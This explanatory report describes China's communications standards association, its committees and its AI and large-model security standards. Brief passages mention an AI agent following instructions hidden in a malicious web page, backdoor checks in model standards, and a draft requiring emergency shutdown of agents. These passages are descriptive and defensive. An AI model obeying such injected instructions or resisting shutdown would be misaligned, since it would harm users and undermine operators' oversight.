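# The China Communications Standards Association and its AI and large-model security standards

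## What is the China Communications Standards Association, and what force do its standards have?

The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) is a non-profit membership organisation in which Chinese telecom operators, equipment makers, internet companies, universities and research institutes write technical standards. These documents set out what a product, network or organisation should do, and often how to test whether it does. The association works under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which supervises the telecom sector and issues the sector's industry standards. It began with telephone and data networks and now also drafts standards for large models (大模型, the usual Chinese term for large pre-trained AI models such as language models), AI agents, AI phones, computing centres and AI security. It is a different body from the Cloud Security Alliance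 (CSA) and the Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC).

### Origins and structure

Before the association existed, the Chinese government made telecom standards itself. *China Communication Standards Association (CCSA)* (Zhao, 2018), a set of training slides for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), describes a "monopoly period" that ended in 1997. The government planned and paid for the projects and drafted, approved and published the standards, and its research institutes led the work.

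The association was founded on 18 December 2002. According to CCSA's annual report for 2014, *2014 年协会年度报告* (2015), the Ministry of Information Industry, which then oversaw the sector, approved the founding with the consent of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards authority. Zhao writes that the main purpose was to have companies lead the writing of standards. The government still approves the association's yearly project plan, and it approves and publishes the finished standards.

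Wu Hequan, then the association's chairman, described it in the annual report as a civil organisation led by the government, with companies as its main body. It is legally an independent non-profit registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, according to a cooperation document from the computing standards body DMTF (2012).

The association's highest authority is the general assembly of its members. Under the assembly are a council, a secretariat, an expert advisory committee and a technical management committee. Technical committees draft the standards, and most of them divide into working groups. Wen Ku is chairman and Dai Xiaohui is secretary-general. Both spoke in those roles at the annual work meeting on 22 January 2026, according to *CCSA Sets Key Work Directions for 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Ke Jixin, an MIIT vice minister, also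 spoke. Xi Guohua, a former vice minister, chairs the association's strategic guidance committee. Wen and Dai still held their posts on 27 July 2026, when they led a meeting of TC485, the national technical committee for communications. Wen passed on MIIT's latest directives on standards at that meeting, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC485 (Communication) held Second Working Meeting in 2026* (2026).

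Organization charts in the association's 2014 annual report and a 2015 slide deck, CCSA (2015), place the secretariat inside the association and name no host institution. They don't support the common claim that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, hosts the secretariat. However, the charts are a decade old and don't show whether the two bodies share staff or premises.

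The association and CAICT have close working ties. An earlier secretary-general, Yang Zemin, had been president of CAICT, then called CATR, and remained its counsellor while running the association's secretariat, according to the ITU profile *Mr Zemin Yang*. The Japanese telecom company NTT, which sat in on the association's work as an observer, reported in *Trends in Standardization Activities in China* (2015) that the association's activities "revolve around" CAICT. MIIT's 2024 plan for its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, formally made CAICT the host of that committee's secretariat.

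### Members and committees

Only organisations can join the association. At the end of 2014 it had 338 full members, 10 associate members and 32 observers. The Chinese term for a full member (全权会员) means "member with full rights", and the term for an associate member (列席会员) describes someone who attends a meeting without a vote. Observers have a smaller role still. NTT's Beijing office, for example, joined one working group as an observer "in order to gather information".

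According to Zhao's figures for 2017, manufacturers made up 74.55% of members and observers, research institutes 8.65%, internet and information service companies 7.38%, and telecom operators 2.54%. Each organisation counts once, regardless of size.

CCSA's members propose projects, write the drafts, send experts to debate them and take turns hosting meetings. In March 2025, for example, the equipment maker ZTE hosted the full meeting of the networks committee (TC3) in Shantou, and Alibaba Cloud hosted the data security working group in Hangzhou, as CCSA (2025) reported in its May newsletter. Foreign companies also have some access. The American chipmaker Qualcomm sent a speaker to the terminals committee's seminar on AI devices in June 2024.

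A company that helps write a requirement may also own a patent on the technology that meets it. The association has had a patent policy since 2007. It encourages members to disclose relevant patents early but does not require them to search for any. A patent holder must then declare whether it will license free of charge, license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse. If the holder refuses, the association looks for another technology or can suggest that the authorities revoke the standard. By 2018 the policy had covered 62 standards and 210 patents or patent applications.

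Several committees deal with AI, mostly as an extension of an older field.

| Committee | Field and connection with AI |
|---|---|
| TC5 | Wireless communication; one working group covers mobile core networks and AI applications, with a subgroup on communication networks for AI agents |
| TC8 | Network and data security, including the security of AI systems |
| TC11 | Mobile internet applications and terminals, including AI phones |
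| Internet and applications committee | Data centres, cloud computing, big data, blockchain and AI, in its 2018 scope |
| TC601 | Big data |
| TC602 | Promotion of AI technology and standards; founded in March 2018 |
| Cloud computing and open source committee | Cloud services and open-source software |

### National, industry and group standards

The association's committees write three kinds of standard, which differ in who approves them. The national authorities issue national standards, coded GB if mandatory and GB/T if recommended. The association contributes to these through two national committees it runs, TC485 for communications and TC543 for communications services, as SESEC's *Who is who in the Chinese standardization* explains. MIIT issues industry standards for the communications sector, coded YD/T. The association itself approves and publishes group standards, coded T/CCSA.

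Industry standards long made up most of the association's output. In 2014 its members completed 465 documents: 379 industry standards, 9 national standards, 17 of the association's own standards and 60 research reports. The number of its own standards, known as group standards, has grown since then. The association published 26 in all of 2017 and 40 in a single notice in July 2024.

The growth follows a change in the law. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, began reforming the standards system, and the association was one of 39 organisations that SAC chose to try out group standards. The revised Standardization Law, which took effect on 1 January 2018, gave group standards legal status. Market participants make a group standard jointly, coordinated by a lawfully established social organisation, to meet the needs of the market and of innovation. The China Association of Communication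 Enterprises, a separate trade body, quoted this definition in a notice to its members (中国通信企业协会, 2022). Members may agree to adopt a group standard, and anyone else may adopt it voluntarily, according to Shenzhen's draft rules under the same law, *深圳市团体标准管理办法*.

The reform also ended mandatory industry standards. Zhao's slides show mandatory standards at national, industry and local level under the old system, and only at national level under the new one. Every YD/T standard is therefore a recommendation, as the "/T" in its code indicates. A ministry may make an industry standard where no recommended national standard exists and a whole industry needs a uniform requirement, and it must file the standard with the national standards authority. The broadcasting regulator's rules under the law, *广播电视和网络视听标准化管理办法*, set these conditions for its own sector.

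The market regulator has since narrowed what industry standards may cover. Measures that CCSA (2024) reported in its August newsletter exclude four subjects: anything that a recommended national standard already covers, general products and services, requirements that span ministries and industries, and the internal management of a ministry. They also forbid using industry standards to create licences, qualifications or supervisory powers. The exclusion of cross-industry requirements complicates AI standards, since banks, hospitals and phone makers may all use the same model. A communications standard on AI presumably needs some tie to networks, devices or telecom services to avoid this exclusion.

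### How a draft becomes an industry standard

An industry standard passes through five stages. First, one or more members submit a proposal, which a committee discusses and which must be included in the plan that MIIT approves. The drafters then circulate a draft for comments (征求意见稿). They revise it into a draft for review (送审稿), which the experts in the working group or committee either pass or send back. The association submits the text that passes to MIIT as a draft for approval (报批稿). MIIT then approves the standard, numbers it and publishes it.

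A committee usually handles texts at several of these stages in one meeting. In Hangzhou in March 2025, TC8's data security group accepted six proposals, five drafts for comments and three drafts for review. TC3 met in Shantou the same week, where it started 63 projects, 57 of them for industry standards, and passed 32 drafts for review.

The last stage can take a while. In 2014 the members completed 388 national and industry standards, but SAC and MIIT issued only 168 that year. Some of the gap may be the ordinary delay between completing a standard one year and issuing it the next.

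Drafting an industry standard can take more than a year. In April 2023 the operator China Telecom, together with CAICT and two other organisations, proposed a standard on technical requirements for 5G core networks that support satellite access. The core network is the part of a mobile system that registers users and routes their traffic. The TC5 group for core networks and AI applications took on the work. The draft describes how the core network should recognise a satellite connection, restrict access according to the user's location, manage the areas in which a phone registers, and comply with rules on lawful interception. The group passed the draft for review on 9 July 2024, fifteen months after the proposal, but it still needed MIIT's approval. The association said it would be the first communications industry standard of its kind once published.

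Six days earlier, on 3 July 2024, the association had issued 40 group standards on its own authority, with no decision needed from MIIT (CCSA, 2024). The technical management committee had reviewed the texts, the association approved them, and they took effect on 1 October. The association "recommends" (推荐) that research, design, production and other organisations use them. They include guides to cutting carbon emissions in the cement and steel industries, a method for rating how much stuttering players will tolerate in a mobile game, and 13 standards on advertising and marketing technology issued jointly with the China Advertising Association. One of the 40, T/CCSA 540-2024, directly concerns AI. It is a guide to evaluating the robustness of AI systems that recognise people by their faces or other biological traits.

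Drafters of a group standard do not have to wait for the ministry, which helps in a field that changes as fast as AI. But a group standard has less authority, because it carries only the association's name. This difference matters less to companies, since neither kind of standard binds them directly.

### How a recommendation gains force

A voluntary standard can still be hard to avoid, for example when a buyer writes it into a tender or contract. The supplier then has to meet the standard to win the sale, and the contract makes it legally binding. Some industry standards are written with this use in mind. YD/T 6640-2025, which covers small cloud systems placed close to factories, is meant for testing and product selection (选型), according to a list of new standards, *34项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2025).

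Regulators can also give a voluntary standard practical force. Another list from the same year, *23项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2025), includes YD/T 6619-2025, on making 5G messaging usable for older people. Its stated uses include designing, supervising, managing and evaluating such services, so an official can judge a company against it even though it isn't mandatory. If a regulation requires compliance with a named standard, the duty comes from the regulation. According to SESEC, MIIT also specifies the standards that devices must meet for network access. In practice, manufacturers must meet those standards to sell such devices.

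The third route is testing under the association's own scheme, called conformity verification. An authorised body tests products and organisations against a published standard, and those that pass receive a certificate. The association began with databases and authorised CAICT's institute for cloud computing and big data to carry out the tests. The first certificate went to 上证所信息网络有限公司, an information network business of the Shanghai Stock Exchange, on 16 July 2024. The company reached level four in a standard for how well an organisation runs and maintains its databases.

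The scheme then expanded from organisations to products. CCSA (2025) reported in its August newsletter that 20 database products from 16 companies, including Tencent Cloud, Huawei Cloud and ZTE, passed in the first half of 2025. The association's deputy secretary-general, Nan Xinsheng, presented the certificates at an industry conference on 16 July 2025, which brought the total to 32. The tests now cover vector databases, which many AI applications use to find related texts or images, and AI agents that maintain databases.

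No law requires a database company to hold one of these certificates. But a bank choosing between two products can ask for a certificate, and a supplier whose competitors have one will want one too. Thirty-two certificates in a year is a small number, so for now the scheme matters mainly as a model the association could extend to other products.

### CAICT as drafter and tester

CAICT proposes and drafts standards in the association's committees, as it did for satellite access, and tests products against the association's standards. In its service catalogue, 中国信通院's *产品服务导册* (2021), CAICT counted 112 ministry-level government documents that it had led or supported in drafting since 2013. The same catalogue offers companies testing, certification and consulting.

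This creates a conflict of interest. An institute that sells tests has a reason to favour requirements it can test, and many of them, even where other requirements would do more for users. People are also less likely to notice a badly chosen test, because those best placed to criticise it may have helped write the requirement behind it.

The association argues that verification gives companies a clear route to compliance and gets standards into use. Combining drafting with testing also helps because drafters know what a clause means, and testing real products soon exposes vague wording. CAICT does not decide alone, since company experts in the working groups review the drafts and the association authorises the tests. This combination is common in China. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, for example, has a similar role in the electronics industry and combines standards work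 with testing and certification.

These are good reasons to trust CAICT's competence, but weaker evidence of its independence. The association authorises CAICT as a tester and also relies on it for much of its drafting, and the companies that review the drafts may later apply for certificates. Published results would help outsiders judge how demanding the tests are. The association's newsletters on the database scheme list companies that passed, but not how many applied or failed.

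## How does the association share AI standards work with other bodies?

The association is one of several Chinese bodies that write AI standards, and their fields overlap. Government plans list the standards China wants without specifying who should write them. MIIT's committee, MIIT/TC1, now manages new industry standards for AI. TC260, the national cybersecurity committee, writes the security standards that matter most to companies launching a generative AI service.

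### The government's plans

SAC and four other agencies, including MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the first plan, *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020). The agencies wanted preparatory research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, and a basic system of AI standards with a platform for testing against them by 2023. They divided the field into eight parts. The last, security and ethics, covered data, algorithms, models and supply chains, along with products such as smart door locks and speakers. The plan had separate headings for brain-inspired computing and quantum computing but none for large models.

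The agencies updated the framework in July 2024 with MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). The new plan has seven components:

- basic general standards, such as terminology and testing methods
- basic support, which includes data, chips, computing centres and development software
- key technologies, among them large models, AI agents and embodied AI (AI that controls a robot or other physical body)
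- intelligent products and services, such as robots, vehicles and phones
- "new-style industrialization", meaning the use of AI in manufacturing
- applications in other industries, such as finance, healthcare and education
- security and governance

The plan also set 2026 targets for China to write more than 50 new national and industry standards, involve more than 1,000 companies in promoting and applying standards, and take part in at least 20 international standards. Group standards don't count towards the 50, so the association can contribute to that target only by helping to draft national and industry standards.

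Under security, the plan lists standards for the whole life cycle of an AI system, covering data, algorithms, models, networks, security management, testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. Under governance, it lists robustness, reliability and traceability, as well as ways to assess fairness, explainability and ethical risk. Neither list includes tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons, or for a model acting outside its operator's control.

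Neither the 2020 nor the 2024 plan names the association. This is weak evidence about its standing, because the plans set out subjects and targets without assigning them to particular drafting bodies. One aim of the 2020 plan, however, is to coordinate national, industry and group standards, the three kinds the association works on.

### MIIT's AI committee and TC602

MIIT published its plan for MIIT/TC1 in the same month as the 2024 guidelines. The committee's founding plan gives it five areas of work:

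- foundations, such as terms, testing and reference architectures
- support, meaning datasets, hardware and software platforms
- models, both general ones and those for a single industry
- operations, including guides to using large models and ratings of how mature an application is
- security governance, which takes in risk prevention, ethics, data security and information security

CAICT hosts the secretariat of MIIT's AI standardization committee and must provide its working conditions and supporting funds. The committee had 41 members when MIIT announced it, according to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024). At its first meeting, in Beijing on 27 December 2024, it approved its charter, drafting procedures and priorities for 2025, according to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*. Xinhua's *China establishes technical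 committee to further AI standardization* (2024) describes it as the first technical committee of this kind the ministry had set up.

By then the association had run its own AI committee, TC602, for almost seven years. TC602 and MIIT/TC1 met side by side on 17 and 18 July 2025. Wen Ku, the association's chairman, said there that the two committees had a "clear division of responsibilities" and coordinated their early review of standards. SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* (2025) reports that TC602 does preparatory research and brings together companies from telecoms, finance, car-making and other industries, while MIIT/TC1 writes and revises industry standards.

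MIIT's project lists support this account. In June 2024, before MIIT/TC1 existed, the ministry invited comments on its *2024年第九批行业标准制修订计划* (2024), a batch of 12 AI projects. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) managed all 12, which had electronics industry codes. MIIT issues several such batches a year, so the association may have had AI projects in others.

The next list, MIIT's *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划* (2025), dates from March 2025 and is also a draft. It contains 46 projects on AI and five on humanoid robots. Of these 51 projects, MIIT/TC1 manages 32, CESI manages 11, a national committee for pig iron and ferroalloys manages eight on steelmaking, and the association manages none. All 32 of MIIT/TC1's projects have YD codes, so a YD/T number on a new AI standard no longer proves that the standard went through the association.

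CAICT's position is much stronger. It is the first or second drafter named in all 27 of MIIT/TC1's AI projects, but in none of the humanoid robot projects. Many of the AI projects also name companies such as Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, and DeepSeek is among the drafters of a standard on the maturity of open-source large models. The ministry also wants quicker results. The 2025 projects have 12 months to finish, compared with 24 for the 2024 batch. None of the 51 titles contains the word 安全 (security or safety), although some of the standards may include security clauses.

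The association probably keeps the AI work that is most closely related to telecoms, such as communication networks for AI agents. General standards for models and agents now go mainly to MIIT/TC1.

MIIT/TC1 has grown quickly. At the end of 2025 it had over 800 member organisations and eight working groups, and 88 standards had passed review in those groups, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. By April 2026 it had more than 1,000 members, the ministry had issued 23 of its standards, and another 261 were at the early research or formal proposal stage.

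These later figures come from SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026), a report on a meeting of the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). AIIA is an industry group, also tied to CAICT, that connects companies with MIIT. The meeting, held in Wuhan on 9 April 2026, drew over 300 participants, and the speakers included CAICT's president and officials from MIIT and both committees. Nan Xinsheng, the vice chair of TC602, called the committee a body for "pre-standardization", the research that comes before a formal draft. TC602 has 14 working groups for this research and had just invited companies to submit papers.

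Suppose several AIIA members want a common test for AI agents. They can study the problem in TC602 and write up a proposed method. If the work matures, it can support an industry standard under MIIT/TC1, or the association can publish it as a group standard. TC602 can influence a subject early, but its members depend on MIIT/TC1 and the ministry for an industry standard.

The two committees have little reason to compete over this work. Wen Ku chairs the association and advises MIIT/TC1, and CAICT is active in both organisations. SESEC sees more potential for competition between MIIT/TC1 and SAC/TC28/SC42, the national AI standards committee under the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). By September 2024, that committee had completed or was working on over 30 national standards and 34 industry standards (SESEC, 2024). It also has considerable influence in the joint AI committee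 of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations.

| Body | Parent or host | Main role in AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| TC602 | The association | Early research, which can lead to group standards |
| MIIT/TC1 | MIIT; secretariat at CAICT | Industry standards |
| AIIA | Industry alliance tied to CAICT | Connects companies with MIIT and the committees |
| SAC/TC28/SC42 | SAC and SAMR | National AI standards, and some for individual industries |
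| TC260 | SAC; secretariat at CESI | National standards on AI security, often in support of CAC rules |

### TC260 and the standard for generative AI

TC260 formally belongs to SAC, but much of its AI work supports regulations from CAC. In July 2023, CAC and six other departments issued interim measures for generative AI services, the first Chinese regulation on the subject. The measures impose general duties, and TC260 turns these into procedures and thresholds. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) matches the duties to the TC260 standards. For example, Article 8 of the measures requires clear rules for people who label training data, and a TC260 standard describes what those rules should contain.

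The central standard is GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, published it in English as SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). CSET translates 安全 as "safety" here because most of the text deals with unintended harm, but the official English title uses "security". The requirements cover training data, the model, and the measures around the service.

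Before collecting training data, a provider must sample each source, such as a website or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the provider may not collect from that source. The provider must sample the data again after collection and apply the same limit before any training. It must also filter all the data and obtain consent for personal information. The same person may not both label and review a piece of data.

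At least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert state power, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical advice. The provider must also check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users.

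An appendix suggests that the provider test all this with a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every risk, and update the bank monthly. It also suggests preparing at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a model that refuses every political question would do badly.

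The third group concerns the service. Providers must tell users about its limits and give them a way to complain. They must also let users stop them from training on what users type, through a setting that should take no more than four clicks to reach. Providers must monitor what users enter and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited content. A model that runs on a phone or other device needs its own security module and a way to receive updates.

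GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, like every YD/T standard, but providers have a stronger reason to follow it. Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator under the 2023 measures. The standard's introduction lists support for filing, testing and evaluation among its purposes, so a provider that ignores the standard risks trouble with its filing. Industry standards on large models are usually not linked to filing in this way.

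The drafters of GB/T 45654 include CESI, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and China Mobile, but not CAICT or the association. Telecom companies can therefore influence national AI security standards without going through the association.

TC260 has since expanded its AI work, and on 20 March 2026 it invited organisations to join a new AI security working group, WG9. Applicants had to be legal entities registered in China, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). The group's 89 members include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Dell and Siemens. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reported that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group.

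WG9 is working on two mandatory standards. One covers AI services that imitate human companions, and the group expects approval in April 2027. CAC proposed the other, on the security of AI agents, and China Mobile leads the drafting. It will require human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs and a way to shut agents down in an emergency. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent is still unclear and that binding rules could hold back a young technology. SAC nevertheless added the standard to its formal work programme in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). Once in force, the standard will bind companies directly, which no standard from the association can do.

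### Work abroad

The association's main international role is in mobile networks. It is one of the seven regional standards organisations that jointly run 3GPP, the project that develops the global specifications for 4G and 5G. Companies join 3GPP through one of these organisations, so Chinese operators and equipment makers can join through the association. The association helps run the project, but the companies have most of the technical influence because they send their own engineers and argue for their own proposals.

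The association also meets regularly with its counterparts in Japan and South Korea. In July 2024 it hosted the 18th meeting in Dunhuang (CCSA, 2024). The 32 participants came from the association, MIIT, Japan's ARIB and TTC, and South Korea's TTA, and they told one another about their recent standards and research topics. The three countries also have a working group on information security, which held its 19th meeting in Beijing in 2025 (CCSA, 2025). These meetings help the organisations learn about each other's plans, but any standard still has to go through a national or international body.

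CAICT and the operators make the Chinese proposals on AI at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms. Examples are F.748.46, on AI agents, and a 2025 proposal for a security benchmark for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. CAICT and the operators are members of the association, but they work at the ITU on their own behalf.

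MIIT/TC1 recently prepared an industry standard for testing embodied AI, and an ITU study group accepted a project for an international version. CAICT's AI institute had already used the draft for a first round of tests, in which six companies completed nine real-world scenarios. CAICT could therefore take part in both the domestic standard and the testing without the association having a visible role.

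Wen Ku named deeper international cooperation as one of the association's four priorities for 2026, according to SESEC. The association has competition from other Chinese bodies in this work. MIIT/TC1's founding plan includes work with international standards organisations, and TC260 set up its own group in spring 2026 to support Chinese proposals on cybersecurity.

### Outside assessments

Foreign analysts pay far more attention to TC260 than to the association. SESEC's 2024 overview of AI security standards describes TC260's programme of 43 current and planned projects and does not mention the association. All the technical documents on CSET's (2025) list of its most notable translations on generative AI safety come from TC260, but the list covers national standards, so it would have excluded industry and group standards anyway. SESEC follows the association's meetings, but its articles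 mostly relay speeches and targets and contain little about whether companies use the association's AI standards.

The debate over enforcement is therefore mostly about TC260. CSET doubts that Chinese AI companies will follow the stricter requirements while they compete fiercely and release new models in quick succession. It also criticises late publication. SAC issued final standards for data labelling and training data in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of either by 19 December. GB/T 45654 refers to both documents, but small developers may not know what they contain, unlike the companies that helped draft them.

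SESEC is more confident that the standards will matter, writing in 2024 that those supporting the generative AI measures were "highly likely to become mandatory regulatory requirements". The two mandatory projects in WG9 show that CAC is willing to make standards mandatory, at least for agents and AI companions. Filing also gives regulators some leverage over a service before it launches.

This leverage weakens after launch. GB/T 45654 requires a new safety assessment after an important model update, but the provider does this assessment itself. A company that updates its model often could make many changes without an outside check, unless the regulator steps in. CSET's doubt is strongest for this period. It applies even more to the association's AI standards, which usually have no filing procedure to back them.

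## What do its AI security standards ask for?

The association's AI security standards mostly deal with known problems in new products, such as attacks on devices, leaks of personal data and faked images. They contain little about dangerous behaviour by a model itself. The security committee, TC8, does much of the standards work. The terminals committee, TC11, is discussing a broad draft on AI phones and other devices.

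### TC8 and its groups

TC8's chair, Fang Binxing, is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The committee held its 33rd plenary in Suzhou from 21 to 24 November 2025. According to CCSA (2025), more than 250 people from operators, equipment makers, security firms, internet companies and research institutes attended. They examined over 100 draft standards and accepted more than 30 proposals for new projects. Nearly 20 other texts advanced to the draft-for-approval stage.

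Five working groups met in Suzhou, on the foundations of security, network security, data security, new technologies and telecom fraud. Two task forces also met, one for connected vehicles and one for cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attack and defence), as did two subgroups on new technologies. One subgroup works on zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request, even those from inside its own network. CCSA reported that TC8 had set up this subgroup at its previous plenary, in Harbin in July. None of the nine groups has AI in its name, so AI projects presumably go to the new-technologies group or to whichever group covers the most closely related older subject.

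Liu Ziqian, a vice chair of TC8 from China Telecom's security company, gave a talk devoted to AI and called 2025 the first year of AI use at scale. Liu described a cloud service as a set of layers, from rented computing power at the bottom, through platforms, data and models, to finished software at the top. Liu said exposure to risk grows towards the top. If so, a secure data centre does little to protect someone whose AI agent follows instructions hidden in a malicious web page. Liu also said companies need to combine early warning, technical detection and emergency response.

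The association's account of the plenary doesn't name any of the drafts, so it is unclear how many of the 30 new projects concern AI.

### The draft on AI phones and other devices

On 15 April 2026, TC11's terminal working group met in Yichang to discuss a draft industry standard on the security of AI terminals ("terminal" is the telecom term for a phone or other user device). The CTTL Terminal Labs, part of CAICT, wrote the draft. CAICT (2026) published a summary of the draft and the discussion that doesn't include the clauses.

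The draft covers the security of the model, the agent, the operating environment and the data. It includes basic requirements for the device and specific ones for AI that runs on it instead of in a data centre.

One set of requirements covers local fine-tuning, in which the phone adjusts a model, often using its owner's messages, photos or habits. The adjusted model may memorise private information and reveal it later. An attacker who can feed the model data may also change how it behaves. CAICT's summary doesn't specify which of these risks the draft addresses.

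The draft requires identity authentication and access control for agents. An agent on a phone may be able to open apps, read messages and pay for things. Authentication establishes which agent is making a request, and access control limits what that agent can do. For example, the phone could let an agent that books travel read the calendar but not messages from the bank.

The draft also requires isolation of hardware accelerators, the chips or parts of chips that run AI models quickly. Several apps may share one accelerator, and without isolation a malicious app might read another app's data from it. Under other requirements, data must be protected throughout its life cycle and generated content must comply with the rules.

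Honor, OPPO, vivo, ZTE, Apple, Samsung, Tencent, Douyin and Ant were among the companies that commented. CAICT lists the main issues but not who took which side:

- **Definitions.** The companies discussed what the draft's terms should mean.
- **Technical designs.** They wanted the standard to allow for different approaches. A clause on isolation written around one company's chip could exclude another's.
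- **Responsibility.** The phone maker, chip supplier, model developer and app developer each control a different part of the device. The standard has to make clear which of them must provide each security function.
- **User experience.** An agent that asks for confirmation at every step is safer, but it is also less useful.
- **Other standards.** The draft has to fit with existing ones, which presumably include TC260's requirement that a model on a device have its own security module.

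In April 2026 the text was still a draft for comments. CAICT, whose laboratory is drafting the requirements, also plans to develop a testing system to go with them, and its summary already gives contact details for companies interested in evaluation.

### The other standards, sorted by harm

For most other AI security standards, public lists give only a number, a title and a few lines on scope. The scope shows what a standard covers, but not what score a product needs to pass. The lists also contain mistakes. In *91项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2026), the entry for an AI platform that helps run networks repeats the scope of a standard on opinion mining.

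Few of the standards in these lists concern AI security. About 60 of the 140 standards in *140项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2024) concern network or data security, but only one of those has "AI" in its title. *120项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2025) has no title on AI security. In the 2026 list, 18 titles contain "AI", but only one also contains 安全 (security or safety).

| Main harm | Standard | Subject | Status |
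|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on systems | T/CCSA 540-2024 | Robustness of AI biometric recognition | Group standard, in effect since 1 October 2024 |
| Attacks on systems, data leaks | AI terminal security | Phones and other devices that run AI | Draft for comments, April 2026 |
| Data leaks | YD/T 4987-2024 | Federated learning | Industry standard, 2024 list |
| Data leaks | YD/T 4994-2024 | Personal information in AI apps on phones | Industry standard, 2024 list |
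| Faked images | YD/T 4985-2024 | Detection of altered images | Industry standard, 2024 list |
| Faked images | YD/T 6931-2026 | Detection of AI-generated images | Industry standard, 2026 list |
| Misuse of a person's likeness | YD/T 6898-2026 | 3D digital humans based on real people | Industry standard, 2026 list |

The lists don't name the committee behind each standard, and some may have come from MIIT/TC1. One possible example is YD/T 6931, whose title begins with "AI, security governance" (人工智能 安全治理), one of MIIT/TC1's areas of work. That committee published a guide to its security governance standards in July 2025, according to CAICT's 2026 report on AI security governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. However, the AI terminal draft has the same label and went through a group of the association, so the label alone doesn't show which committee a standard came from.

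### Attacks on AI systems, and AI in cyber defence

T/CCSA 540-2024 helps developers, operators and outside testers judge whether a biometric system is robust. A robust face recognition system, for example, should still work in poor light and not accept a photograph in place of a person. According to CCSA's notice issuing the guide, it contains an evaluation framework, the factors that affect robustness and methods for each stage of the system's life. The notice doesn't include test conditions or pass marks. Neither the notice nor the three lists of industry standards has an entry specifically on facial recognition.

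The same notice includes T/CCSA 549-2024, a security test for automated advertising tools, which has a more detailed scope. Testers check for malicious behaviour and examine the tool's code, algorithms, data storage, components and privacy agreement, among other things. The scope covers scripts and software kits and doesn't mention AI, but many of the checks would also make sense for an AI agent.

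TC8's task force on connected vehicles also works on automated driving systems, which depend on AI. At its meeting in Beijing in January 2025, it advanced an industry standard on the cybersecurity of these systems, as CCSA (2025) reported. The meeting drew 58 people from 35 organisations, including carmakers and telecom operators.

Telecom operators already use AI to defend their own networks. According to CAICT's governance report, China Mobile's Fujian branch combines large models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, with smaller models trained for security tasks. The branch wanted to speed up analysis, reduce false alarms and let less specialised staff do the work. China Unicom uses AI to classify its data by sensitivity and to detect and block risky transfers.

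None of the industry standards in the three lists sets requirements for AI defence systems. The closest is YD/T 6002-2024, a framework for building knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) for cyber ranges. Operators therefore have no common test of how many attacks an AI defence system misses or whether an attacker can mislead it.

A standard on sharing threat intelligence may come later. In November 2025, MIIT invited comments on plans for 325 industry standards, as GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publicly solicits opinions* (2025) reported. One is titled "Technical Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Security Governance and Security Threat Intelligence Sharing". The title suggests that companies would exchange information about attacks, but it doesn't show whether these would be attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, or both.

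### Data leaks

YD/T 4987-2024 sets technical requirements and matching test methods for federated learning in telecom and internet services. Federated learning lets several organisations train a model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model, which a central system usually combines. Two banks could build a fraud detector this way without showing each other their customers' transactions. The changes can still reveal something about the records, so the method needs testing.

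YD/T 4994-2024 covers personal information in AI applications on phones and other mobile devices. It sets out basic principles, defines the responsibilities of companies in the supply chain and classifies the personal information that these applications handle, with technical requirements and assessment methods for each type. Treating the types separately makes sense because a leaked voice recording or face scan can do more lasting damage than a leaked search term, and users can't change their face as they would a password.

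Two related standards cover other settings in which organisations handle shared or sensitive data. YD/T 6000-2024 sets requirements and tests for data sandboxes, closed environments in which people can analyse data without taking it away. YD/T 6487-2025 rates companies that produce and label training data. Security is one of its seven headings, which also include staff and project management, so a company's overall rating may be a poor guide to how well it protects the data.

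### Fraud, faked images and unlawful content

TC8's working group on telecom fraud presented ten anti-fraud standards at its third-anniversary event in Kunming on 7 January 2025. Officials from MIIT's cybersecurity bureau and the Ministry of Public Security's criminal investigation bureau attended, along with nearly 100 experts. The police officials wanted industry to apply its standards and work more closely with police on fraud. Their presence gives these standards more weight than most voluntary standards have.

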